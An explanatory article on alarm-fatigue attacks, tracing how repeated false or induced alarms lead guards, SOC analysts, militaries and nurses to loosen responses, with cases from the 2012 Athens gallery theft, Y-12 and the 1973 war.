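# Alarm-fatigue attacks: how repeated false alarms lead defenders to loosen or switch off automatic responses

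## What is an alarm-fatigue attack?

In an alarm-fatigue attack, the attacker deliberately sets off a defence's alarm again and again until the people who answer it stop responding or make it less sensitive, and then carries out the real attack. The attacker only needs to be able to trigger the alarm at will and get away before anyone learns why it went off.

Suppose a thief wants to enter a warehouse that has a motion sensor covering its back door. The thief sets off the sensor repeatedly over a week, and each time the guard checks and finds nothing. The guard decides that the sensor is faulty or that an animal is setting it off, and switches it off until a technician can come. The thief then walks in through the back door. *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (Schneier, 2012) recounts a gallery theft in Athens that went much the same way.

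The chapter *Locks and Alarms* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* explains that an attacker can defeat a burglar alarm by stopping it from working, or merely by persuading the guards that it has become unreliable. The same principle applies to computer networks, where the guards are a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer alarms and decides what to do about them.

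### The parts of a defence, and how people loosen them

This kind of defence begins with a detector, such as a motion sensor or a program that inspects network traffic. Any event that makes the detector raise an alarm is a trigger, whatever its cause. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the alarm goes off. The next step is assessment, when someone works out whether the threat is real. The last is the response, such as a guard going out or an engineer taking a machine off the network. Walls and locks help by delaying an intruder during these steps.

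People can loosen such a defence in four ways, each acting at a different point. All four appear in the documentation for Windows account lockout, which blocks an account after a set number of wrong passwords. The right-hand column below follows Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold*.

| Loosening | Where it acts | The sensor at the back door | Account lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Threshold | Trip only for something bigger than a dog | Allow more wrong passwords before locking |
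| Add an exclusion | Detector | Ignore the strip of floor by the air vent | Never lock the built-in Administrator account |
| Reduce the response to a notice | Response | Log the trip for the morning shift | Alert staff to failed sign-ins and lock nobody |
| Switch it off | Detector or response | Disconnect the sensor | Set the threshold to 0 |

Each of these changes can be sensible. Microsoft leaves out the Administrator account so that somebody can always sign in to repair the damage. But the changes fail in different ways. A higher threshold makes the detector less sensitive everywhere. An exclusion (a standing exception for a named source, file or pattern, also known as a whitelist entry) stops detection only for what it covers, so it is safe only as long as no attacker can exploit that exception. A notice preserves the evidence but loses the speed of an automatic response, so staff may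 learn of an intrusion only after it has happened.

### False alarms and induced alarms

A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no attack. Some false alarms come from faults, such as a loose wire or a badly written detection rule. Others come from harmless events that the detector registers correctly, such as a fox crossing the yard or a nightly backup that copies files in bulk, as a thief might.

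Official usage often distinguishes false alarms from nuisance alarms. Roundtree and Chalk (2017), in *Glossary of Security Terms for Nuclear Power Reactors*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reserve "false alarm" for an alarm with no apparent cause. They call an alarm with an identified harmless cause, such as snow, an animal or tall grass, a "nuisance alarm". The US Department of Energy, in *Nuisance Alarm*, likewise requires a known stimulus unrelated to any intrusion. SOC analysts make a different distinction. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who attributed most of their supposed false positives to "benign triggers". These are correct alarms about behaviour the organisation has a legitimate reason for, such as running an outdated version of Java to support an old system. These distinctions matter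 more to whoever has to repair the detector than to an attacker, because a guard called out for nothing learns much the same lesson whether the cause was a loose wire or a fox, so "false alarm" can cover both.

An induced alarm is one that an attacker sets off on purpose and makes look like a false one. The detector was right on Monday, because there was a hostile person at the back door. But the guard found nothing, so the alarm was logged as "nothing found", next to the entry for the fox. An induced alarm that leaves no trace even meets the nuclear regulator's definition of a false alarm, since "without an apparent cause" describes what the guard could find and not what happened. Whoever reads the log at the end of the month to decide whether the sensor is too sensitive is therefore using figures that the attacker has influenced.

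### Why most alarms are false

Induced alarms would stand out if real ones were the norm. They are not, even with a good detector, and the reason is arithmetic.

A network might have one million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. If its detector catches 90% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of alarms are real. Catching all ten hostile events would raise that share to only about 1%. The share depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real at the 90% detection rate, the detector could flag no more than one harmless event in about 111,000.

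Statisticians call the mistake of ignoring how rare something is the base-rate fallacy. For example, if a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this to computer security, using a hypothetical small installation with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If a detector caught both intrusions and raised a false alarm on one event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per thousand events, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that such a low share would quickly "teach" the security officer to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to check them all. He acknowledged that this was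 a guess based on studies of operators in power stations and mills, since nobody had yet run the experiment on computer intrusion alarms.

Axelsson's traffic figures were also assumptions, but measured figures now exist, and they are worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alarms that the SOC of an American supercomputing centre collected between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day, of which 0.01% were linked to a successful attack. Benign triggers made up 49%. At least another 27% came from failed attacks, which are not false alarms in the sense used above, but which a busy analyst will mostly want to skip. Even the 0.01% overstates how many separate attacks there were, since one break-in can produce many alarms. A single hijacked database server set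 off more than a thousand in November 2021. There were 11 successful attacks in the whole period, and the network alarms could not have caught 4 of them. These figures come from one unusually open site, which outside researchers connect to from all over the world. A company behind a strict firewall would presumably have a different mix.

Raising the alarm threshold is the obvious way to reduce false alarms, but it also reduces detections. The same trade-off applies to individual detection rules. Rule writers expect rules that match a general characteristic to catch more variants of an attack, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of which rules create needless work for a security operations center (SOC), found that such rules significantly increase the workload. *Locks and Alarms* points out that at physical sites, false alarms are easiest to control close to the protected object, but guards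 need a warning from the outer fence, where weather and traffic set off false alarms.

Frequent false alarms give the attacker cover. Ten induced alarms added to a thousand false ones will not seem odd to anyone, and an analyst who assumes the next alarm is false will be right more than 99 times in 100. Whether it is sensible to stop checking, though, depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed attack would do.

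### Overload, conditioning and attrition

There are three routes from repeated alarms to an open door, and an attacker may use more than one of them at once.

*Overload* means that so many alarms arrive that nobody examines the real one. An attacker might set off several thousand alarms in an hour so that the alarm from the actual break-in waits at the back of the queue. *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, 2016) models this queue for a guarded site. If an operator needs 45 seconds to assess an alarm, one operator can clear at most 1,920 in 24 hours. The model site had 272 sensors which, at the most sensitive setting, produced about 2,720 alarms a day. With one operator, the backlog never cleared and the probability of intercepting an intruder fell to zero, but three operators could handle the load. The researchers had no data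 on real operators and used illustrative values, so the result shows how queues behave but is weak evidence about any particular control room.

In *conditioning*, the defender learns from repeated alarms to treat a trigger as harmless, as the warehouse guard did with the cat. A few alarms can be enough. The guard had plenty of time to examine each alarm properly that week, and doing so convinced him that the cat was the cause. The idea is older than computer networks. Axelsson cites advice from a 1948 work that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm during the facility's normal operation, when the staff are more used to false alarms and so more lax.

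In the *attrition* route, responding becomes such a burden that the defender loosens the response even while suspecting an attack. According to *Locks and Alarms*, many police forces stop sending a car to a site after typically three to five false alarms in a year, until the alarm company or another keyholder has gone to check. The police have other calls to answer, so they may do this without having concluded that the site is safe.

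Distinguishing the routes is useful because they need different remedies. Hiring more analysts shortens a queue of alerts, but it will not change the mind of a guard who thinks a cat is setting off the alarm.

### Responses that fire without a human

So far, a person has had to assess the alarm before the response begins. That delay helps an intruder, who has little time. Bandlow and colleagues describe a timeline that starts at the first alarm. An operator then decides that the alarm is valid and calls the response force, and the defence succeeds if the force arrives before the intruder has finished. The longer the operator takes to assess the alarm, the less time the force has to get there.

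Defenders of a computer network may have very little time to act. In the 2021 break-in at the supercomputing centre, the attacker found an open database port at 03:42 and was downloading files to the server by 03:44. Few organisations can count on someone being alert in those two minutes, so some use an *automatic response*, a defensive action such as blocking an account or isolating a machine that happens without a human decision at that moment. A *pre-delegated response* is an automatic response that people have authorised in advance because waiting for approval would be too slow. The same centre began using one in 2020, a router that blocks the addresses behind some kinds of alarm in real time.

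Alahmadi and colleagues write that most SOCs want to avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because they do not trust the alarms enough. The researchers cite the American retailer Target, whose malware detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically during its 2013 breach, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

Account lockout follows a fixed rule, so it responds the same way however many times it is triggered. But anyone who can meet the rule's condition can trigger it, and the condition is only a handful of wrong passwords. Microsoft's documentation warns that an attacker might lock every account in an organisation this way with no special privileges and without signing in. Changing the threshold does not prevent this. Margosis (2014), in *Configuring Account Lockout*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, observes that it makes no difference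 to an automated attack whether the threshold is 5 or 50.

The people who own the rule then come under pressure to loosen it. Margosis describes how Microsoft changed its own recommended threshold. The Windows 7 guidance set it at 50 wrong passwords, which, with a 15-minute lockout, allowed an attacker up to 200 guesses an hour. For Windows 8, Microsoft cut it to 5 after long discussion with outside bodies, including the US National Security Agency. In 2014 Microsoft raised it to 10 because support engineers had seen so many accidental lockouts from phones and tablets that kept retrying an old password.

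Margosis does not mention an attacker being involved in that last change. But a helpdesk gets the same calls whether a forgotten tablet or an attacker locked the account, and Microsoft's documentation offers a threshold of 0, meaning no lockout at all, as one of two countermeasures for organisations worried about deliberate lockouts. Organisations that choose it are expected to require complex passwords for everyone and have a reliable way to alert administrators to runs of failed sign-ins. The lockout in Microsoft's newer cloud service is designed to block attackers without blocking genuine users, though the company does not guarantee that a genuine user will never be locked out.

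## Has the tactic worked against guards and armed forces?

The tactic has worked against guards at least once, in a case that investigators later reconstructed almost step by step. On the night of 8 January 2012, a man repeatedly set off a door alarm at the National Gallery in Athens until the guard disabled it. He then left with a Picasso, a Mondrian and an old Italian drawing. Most other cases are less clear-cut. In some, nobody set off the alarms on purpose, and in others the defender knew who was doing it and stopped responding anyway.

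### The balcony door in Athens

The fullest account is the 2021 confession of the thief, a construction worker named George Sarmantzopoulos, which appears at length in Stoilas (2021), *'The biggest mistake of my life'*. He told police that he had watched the gallery for about six months. He knew when the guards changed shift, which of them smoked, and that the financial crisis had reduced their numbers. That Sunday evening he waited in a wooden storehouse in the grounds until the museum had closed. Then he found a balcony with an unsecured door, and something beeped when the door moved.

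At first he thought the beep meant he had failed. He walked off, smoked a few cigarettes and came back twenty minutes later. This time he opened the door, stepped inside, shut it behind him and hid in a corridor while the guard came past, muttering. By his own account, he decided only then to carry out the theft by annoying the guard into blaming the alarm. He went back to the door and opened and closed it several more times without going in.

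If that is true, he worked out the tactic after he arrived, from the guard's behaviour. He had learned from the first visit how long the guard took to come and how little of the building the guard searched. The guard had already walked past an intruder once. Such a shallow check tells the defender almost nothing, even though an attacker can learn from it.

The police described the same hours from the guard's side in a statement carried by Greek Reporter. The guard went to the first alarm, saw nobody and no sign of a break-in, and turned it off. More alarms followed, with nobody there each time, and he disabled at least one because he believed the system was malfunctioning. *Twitter user @ArtFreak, (George S) sentenced in the theft of a Picasso* (2023), a post by the art-crime research group ARCA, reports six or seven door openings.

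The guard was alone in a large building with an alarm he had reason to distrust, so a fault was the most likely explanation for the first beep and probably for the second. Greece's public service inspector general later found that the gallery's alarm system was already prone to false alarms because of dead or missing batteries, Dawn reported. The guards had no radios and no training for the job. Nobody had upgraded the gallery's security since 2000, and a three-day strike had cut the staff on duty.

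By the sixth alarm, a faulty sensor was a worse explanation, and the guard could easily have tested it by trying the door handle. If the sensor had been the only problem, the door would have been locked, but it was either unlocked or had been forced. The guard seems to have been looking for a person or for damage.

At about four in the morning, Sarmantzopoulos crawled into the exhibition space and waved his arms to test the motion sensors. He heard no siren and wrongly concluded that the guard had switched those off too. A sensor in the exhibition area alerted the guard, who arrived shouting and saw a man running away. The thief dropped a second Mondrian on the way out. The police estimated that the break-in lasted about seven minutes.

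The guard had loosened only part of the system, and the rest still detected the thief, but too late. The door alarm was the one that gave time to respond, and without it the next sensor was in the same room as the paintings.

The accounts agree on that outline and differ on much of the detail.

| Point | Police statement, January 2012 | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 19:58 | After 21:00, according to the confession |
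| The balcony door | Forced, then left closed | Unlocked, according to the confession and the inspector general |
| Final alarm | 4:30 | 4:52 in Proto Thema; shortly before 5:00 in Dawn |
| Number of thieves | One or more | One, according to the confession |

The times, which come from Greek Reporter, Proto Thema's *Break-in at the National Gallery* (2012) and Dawn, matter less than whether the thief forced the door. If he did, the guard missed physical evidence at the first check, but if the gallery had left it unlocked, there was nothing to see. According to DW, the police at first suspected an accomplice but later thought the man had probably worked alone. ARCA wonders whether a bumbling amateur would spend six months preparing. The man who confessed was also asking for leniency, so he had good reason to make the affair sound improvised, and he received a six-year suspended sentence, according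 to ANA-MPA's *Man receives 6-year suspended prison sentence for stealing three paintings*. But the central sequence of events does not depend on his confession, since the police had described it nine years earlier and it also appears in the Associated Press report in Artdaily's *Two Paintings by Pablo Picasso and Piet Mondrian stolen* (2012).

The false alarms conditioned the guard and deceived him, but how much they contributed to the theft is harder to say. Later investigations blamed a shortage of money for the lack of guards, the outdated alarm system and the reduced camera coverage, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How a Self-Professed 'Art Freak' Pulled Off a Bold Heist*. The thief said that the museum had one guard when it should have had five. With five, one could have sat by the door until morning, and the unreliable alarm could have done little harm.

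### When the police stop coming

Ross Anderson's chapter *Locks and Alarms* uses an almost identical burglary as a textbook exercise. His imaginary art thief, Bruno, picks a stormy night, sets off a gallery's alarm without leaving hard evidence that the alarm was real, and hides in the bushes while the guards look round. When he does it again half an hour later, the guards stay indoors.

Anderson classes this as a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable without breaking into it. Here the service is the response force. The sensor works throughout, so a test the next day would find no fault. He adds that in electronic warfare, radar operators perform worse once more than about 15% of alarms are false, and that most people who answer burglar alarms face a far higher rate. He offers the 15% figure as experience in the field, without a study behind it, so it is best treated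 as a rule of thumb until the laboratory evidence comes in.

In Athens the response force was already in the building. Anderson thinks induced alarms work especially well against sites with no guards at night, where someone has to drive over. Often the police have to do this, and many forces stop coming after three to five false alarms a year.

This rule helps attackers because only a few false alarms are needed to trigger it. The site's ordinary false alarms presumably count as well, so after a stormy winter a shop may be one or two alarms away from losing its police response before any thief targets it. The attacker also does not have to convince the police that the alarm is faulty, because the rule applies whatever they suspect.

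From the police's point of view, this is a sensible way to save resources, though building owners bear the consequences. Anderson points out that the success of the alarm industry has greatly increased the number of alarms, which has made the police less patient. Some forces soften the rule by giving priority to alarms that a dispatcher has confirmed by video.

In Anderson's strongest version of the attack, Bruno leaves the sensors alone and cuts the telephone line that connects the alarm to the outside world. He then hides and counts the people in uniform who arrive and leave. If the numbers match, the custodian has probably decided to have the line repaired in the morning, and Bruno has several hours to act. Anderson calls this more or less the standard way to attack a bank vault. Schneier (2006), in *Burglars Foil Alarm Systems*, describes burglars who used this attack on closed shops.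 They waited while the police answered the alarm and found nothing, then stole a weekend's takings.

Cutting the line is a better attack than rattling the door. The thief in Athens had to make a working alarm seem broken, but a cut line really is broken, so a guard who reports a communications fault is wrong only about the cause. One cut is enough, whereas the thief had to rattle the door several times. The cut also disconnects every sensor in the building from the people who would respond, so it does not matter which sensors the guard still trusts.

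Cutting a bigger cable makes the same attack work by overloading the police. Anderson describes thieves in New Jersey who cut three main telephone cables, knocking out phones and alarms in three police stations and thousands of homes and businesses. They then stole watches worth $2.1 million wholesale from a distributor. In Oklahoma, a deputy sheriff cut off 50,000 homes in Tulsa before burgling a narcotics warehouse. These failures could not have been mistaken for false alarms, but the police had no way of knowing which of several thousand buildings with dead alarms to visit.

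### Y-12, where nobody induced the alarms

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut their way into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the building that holds most of America's bomb-grade uranium, splashed it with human blood, spray-painted slogans on it and beat on the wall with a hammer. The activists had not set off false alarms beforehand to wear down the guards, but animals had been triggering the sensors for a long time. The case therefore shows how ordinary false alarms can weaken a well-funded guard force's response even when no attacker causes them.

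In the best-known account, false alarms explain nearly everything that went wrong. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), wildlife set off the motion detectors so often that the guards assumed every alarm was false and ignored the detectors. The Center for Public Integrity writes that persistent false alarms had "schooled" the people monitoring the sensors to ignore them.

The official inquiry is messier. It is the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), and the inspectors who wrote it found a whole row of failures:

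- The guard force knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but did not promptly send anyone to look.
- An officer inside the building used a movable camera to check, which the rules did not allow. The camera showed the trespassers, and he failed to notice them.
- Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port beside him.
- Officers who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work, which they said often happened at night without warning.
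- A fixed camera covering the spot had been out of service for about six months.
- The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle on the phone, and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

The evidence about false alarms comes mainly from one remark. A senior official at headquarters thought that they, together with too many "compensatory measures", may have led to complacency among the guards. A compensatory measure is a substitute for broken equipment, such as sending an officer to check why a sensor went off when the camera that should show the cause is dead. Y-12 relied on such measures heavily. Neile Miller, second in command at the agency that oversees the site, explained in written answers to the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013) that they were often cheaper for the contractor than repairs. The camera repairs were quick. According to AIP's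 *Tough Questions on Weapons Lab Security Breach at House Hearing*, one camera only had to be switched back on, and the other took 24 hours to fix.

The effect of the false alarms can be only partly separated from that of the other failures. Silencing an alarm without looking, as one officer did, is what conditioning would produce, and it is hard to think of another reason for it except laziness. Conditioning explains the behavior of the officer with the camera less well, because he did check, but badly. Reducing false alarms would not have fixed the broken camera or got the first responder out of his car.

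The two biggest problems, broken cameras and false alarms set off by animals, also made each other worse. An operator with a working camera can check a false alarm by glancing at a screen. Without one, somebody has to go to the fence, so each broken camera made every animal alarm more work to check. Meanwhile, the long record of animal alarms made the trip seem pointless. The combined effect was closer to a product than a sum, so it can't sensibly be split into a percentage for each cause.

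Officials also disagreed about how much the false alarms mattered. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, gave the House Armed Services Committee a list of the chief problems that covered maintenance, response plans, competing priorities, communication and oversight. He left out false alarms, but listed reducing them among the first repairs. The subcommittee's chairman, Michael Turner, counted "sky-high" false and nuisance alarm rates among the warning signs that people had known about beforehand. *Y-12 security breach 'obvious dereliction of duty'* (Huotari, 2012) reports that lawmakers at that week's hearings also heard that the animals might have "numbed" the guards. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because nobody measured how the guards answered alarms before the break-in, which leaves nothing to compare that night with.

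Y-12 was already spending more than $50 million on a new alarm system called Argus. *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), a later audit by the Inspector General's office, found that the project had kept the old sensors and wiring cabinets to save money. Argus was more sensitive than its predecessor, which in effect lowered the alarm threshold unintentionally, and the old sensors now produced nearly 25% more false and nuisance alarms. Going by the dates in the audit, the change-over began around the end of 2011, so the extra alarms had probably been arriving for some months when the activists came through the fence.

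Huotari (2013), in *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion*, reported that in May 2013 the site announced a significant reduction in false alarms. The auditors found that false and nuisance alarms averaged more than 35% of everything the operators handled over the 27 months from May 2012 to July 2014. Both statements can be true, because the average includes the bad months before the repairs. But the operators were still telling the auditors that the alarms kept distracting them from their work. A rate of 35% is far lower than at the supercomputing centre, where analysts can expect nearly every alarm to be unimportant, but it is still more than twice Anderson's rule of thumb, at a site where one missed alarm could matter a great deal.

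Nobody deceived the guards at Y-12, whatever habits they had fallen into. Managers economised by putting off cheap repairs, a decision that is hard to call sensible. Representative Loretta Sanchez told the hearing that the contractor had skipped maintenance that would have reduced the false alarms, yet had still earned a rating of "excellent" for its security work.

### Armed forces and patient opponents

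Armed forces face the same problem, but with more money involved and longer delays. An opponent who is free to hold exercises, mobilise or fly near a border can set off their alarms at will, and can usually give a legitimate reason for doing so.

In February 1942 three large German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, sailed home from Brest through the English Channel, passing Dover in daylight. British coastal radar should have given early warning, but the Germans had been jamming it, weakly at first and then more strongly in small steps, so the operators thought the interference was natural and got used to working through it. By the day of the breakout the jamming was strong enough to blind many of the sets. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Ministry, described the gradual jamming in his memoirs.

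This case differs from a burglar alarm that goes off and then stops, because the interference itself should have worried people. If every set on the south coast had been jammed in one morning, somebody would have asked why. But the interference got only slightly worse each day, so no single day stood out.

This was deception, and believing it saved the British no money or effort. As at Y-12, the deception was only one of several causes. Radar failed on aircraft patrolling off Brest that night. British planners had expected the ships to pass Dover in the dark. The fighter pilots who first recognised the ships kept radio silence until they had landed. Better radar operators would have given the British more time, but it is unclear how they would have used it.

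Egypt's approach to the October 1973 war looks more like the gallery door case. Egypt repeatedly called up reservists that year, moved troops towards the Suez Canal and sent them home again. Israel also relied on reservists, and calling them up took workers out of the economy. In the spring, when war seemed close, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, and no war came. In the autumn the Egyptians massed again under cover of an exercise, and Zeira again thought war unlikely. Israel ordered a large-scale mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before the attack.

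Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, later wrote that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had explained the delay in mobilising by saying that Sadat had already made him mobilise twice, at ten million dollars each time. The story flatters Sadat, and the ten million is not an audited cost. Historians also disagree about whether the spring build-up was a feint or a real plan that Sadat postponed. The Israelis could have drawn the same lesson either way, since in both cases they had mobilised for an attack that did not come.

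Conditioning probably wasn't the main cause. Israeli intelligence already believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Officers who held that belief would have discounted the autumn exercise even if there had been no alarm in the spring. The spring alarm made the sceptics look right and caution look expensive. The Israelis were therefore partly deceived and partly trying to save money, which was easier to defend before the attack than after it.

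Taiwan is the clearest case of a defender who knowingly loosened a response. Chinese military aircraft regularly fly into its air defence identification zone, an area of mostly international airspace where Taiwan seeks to identify approaching aircraft. For some time its air force sent up jets to meet them, which burned fuel and wore out aircraft and pilots. In October 2020 the defence minister told parliament that the year's bill had reached about 25.5 billion Taiwan dollars, or nearly 900 million US dollars. The following March a deputy minister told legislators that the air force no longer scrambled every time and was tracking many of the flights with ground-based missile units. In 2025 the ministry still reported in its daily bulletins that it was responding with a mix of patrol aircraft, naval ships and shore-based missile systems.

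The flights wear Taiwan down without tricking it, since the aircraft are real, the alarm is correct, and everybody knows who set it off. Taiwan still detects and tracks them, and has been careful to cut back only the most expensive way of responding. That looks like sensible economising, and it is much safer than what the guard in Athens did, which was to give up detection itself.

Sending up fewer jets saves money, but it might leave too few in the air if one of these flights began an attack, and the officers watching it would have seen many similar flights turn for home. Radar can show them where an aircraft is, but not what its pilot intends to do next. Peacetime statistics can't settle whether the savings are worth the risk, because flights that turn back provide very little evidence about one that attacks.

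### The attempts nobody hears about

All of these cases came to light because something went wrong for the defender, which is a reason to read them with caution. If a burglar rattles a door four times, sees the guard come out promptly each time and goes home, the attack has failed. The log will contain four false alarms, perhaps with a note about the wind, and nobody will investigate or write up the attempt.

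The Athens case is on record because a Picasso was stolen, and the thief's account emerged only when he confessed nine years later. Failed attempts are known mostly from anecdotes. In the comments on Schneier's post about the telephone lines, one reader remembers a gang that cut thousands of lines by taking a chainsaw to a local exchange. The police inspector on duty guessed why and sent patrols all over the district, and they caught the gang in the act. Another reader recalls thieves who set off a company's alarms at random over a long period, until everyone concluded that the system had an unknown fault. The police caught them by a fluke. Neither story includes a name or date that anyone could check. They at least suggest that the tactic sometimes fails, and that when it does, someone has usually asked what purpose an unexplained fault might serve.

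The missing cases must include some successes as well as failures. An owner who finds the stockroom empty and the alarm disconnected may well tell the insurer that the alarm had been malfunctioning for weeks, and never learn that the burglar was the cause. The military record is missing failures of the tactic, because no battle is named after an army that answers a feint calmly and loses nothing, or that correctly ignores one.

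The tactic's success rate is unknown because there is no reliable count of attempts. The cases are better evidence of how the tactic works than of how often it succeeds. In Athens, it required only an alarm with a history of faults, one tired guard to answer it, and a way to trigger it that left nothing for him to find.

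## Why do people stop answering alarms?

The guard in Athens stopped trusting his door alarm in a single evening. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond more slowly, or less often, to an alarm that has been wrong before. Laboratory experiments, mostly with students, have produced the effect many times, but it is harder to find among people at work. One study found that hospital nurses slowed down after a run of pointless alarms, but a larger study by the same research group found no such link. American air traffic controllers kept responding even though nearly half of their collision alerts were false. The false-alarm rate matters, but it does not reliably predict on its own how people will respond.

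### Shocks, cockpit alarms and a badly designed gauge

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published the first long series of experiments on false alarms in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them with another. Physical signs such as heart rate showed less fear the second time. Later experiments added complications, such as giving people another task to do. The basic result is about fear, though, and a guard who no longer feels alarmed may still check the alarm.

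In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, meaning they answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. When half were true, for example, they answered about half. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none.

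If nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones, matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true is a poor strategy. If 25% of alarms are true and someone answers a random 25% of them, they miss three-quarters of the real alarms, and three-quarters of their trips are still wasted. They make the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would miss no real ones. Which of these is better depends on how much harm a missed alarm does, but matching never beats the better of the two. However, someone who still answers a few alarms has a chance of noticing when they start to be real, unlike someone who ignores them all.

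Missed events also damage trust, but in a different way. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is what people do when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is what they do while it is silent. In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no help. The other three had a spoken alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. A real failure occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. The alert prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The alert prone to misses gave no false alarms but caught only 8 failures.

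Students with the perfect alert took 0.41 seconds to respond to a true alarm. Students with no alert took 0.91 seconds, and those with the alert prone to false alarms took even longer, 1.69 seconds. The latter still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but they seem to have checked the gauge before answering.

Students whose alert was prone to misses responded at once when it sounded and watched the gauge themselves the rest of the time. The false-alarm group also kept watching the gauge during silences, even though their alert never missed a failure, and their joystick work suffered. The simple theory was only half right, because misses left compliance intact but false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance.

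This evidence might lead a defender to prefer an alarm that misses some real events to one that gives false alarms. But the students could always look at the gauge, whereas a guard can't watch every door all night, so a break-in that the sensor misses will probably go unnoticed. The experiment was also small, with eight students to a group, and the researchers told the students beforehand which kind of mistake their alert would make.

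The experiments support the idea behind Ross Anderson's 15% rule of thumb for radar operators, but not the number itself. Bliss and colleagues found a gradual decline with no obvious cut-off, and they tested no false-alarm rate below 25%.

### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospitals provide some of the best field evidence, because bedside monitors raise huge numbers of alarms and researchers can film who responds. Researchers usually count how many alarms are *actionable*, meaning that the patient needed someone to do something. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues) covered studies published up to April 2015 and found that the actionable share ranged from less than 1% to 36%. It was 20% to 36% on adult wards and 1% on one children's ward. The share doesn't seem to have improved much since. A more recent review,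 *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cites estimates that up to 94% of alarms need no action.

Many of these alarms are accurate. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) found that 76% of alarms in a children's intensive care unit were accurate, but only 13% required action. On a general ward in the same hospital, 39% were accurate and 1% required action. SOC analysts would call the accurate alarms that needed no action benign triggers.

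It is hard to say how many patients have died because staff had grown used to alarms. The Joint Commission (2013), which accredits American hospitals, cited a federal database that recorded more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. According to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, hospitals and other providers reported 98 alarm-related events to the Commission's own, more detailed database between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of those patients died. Such events are known to be underreported.

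But "alarm-related" covers more than fatigue. HCPLive's *Recommendations to reduce alarm fatigue issued by Joint Commission* lists the main contributing factors as missing or inadequate alarm systems, wrong settings and alarms that staff couldn't hear in all areas. Bonafide and colleagues, citing the same Joint Commission alert, write that it named alarm fatigue as the most common factor. Whichever account is right, a nurse who never heard an alarm didn't miss it because of fatigue, so the death counts show only that alarm failures in general can kill.

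The better test is whether nurses respond more slowly after many pointless alarms. Paine and colleagues found only two studies that compared alarm exposure with response time. In one of them, the Bonafide study, researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children for a total of 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse who was out of the room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm, and counted the alarms at that child's bedside in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

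| Pointless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response time | Ward: modelled response time | Ward: time by which nurses had answered 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The apparently strong cry-wolf effect on the ward came from the slower half of the responses. After 80 or more pointless alarms, nurses still answered half of the next ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than after a quiet spell, but some of the others went unanswered for an hour. The nurses may have stopped caring about certain alarms, or they may have been busy with another patient. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was.

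The other study, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, looked at adults on an orthopaedic ward. Nurses took about 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds to reach the others. But Paine and colleagues note that the study found no link between response time and exposure to *false* alarms. If the number of alarms slows nurses down whether or not the alarms are false, overload is a more likely explanation than conditioning.

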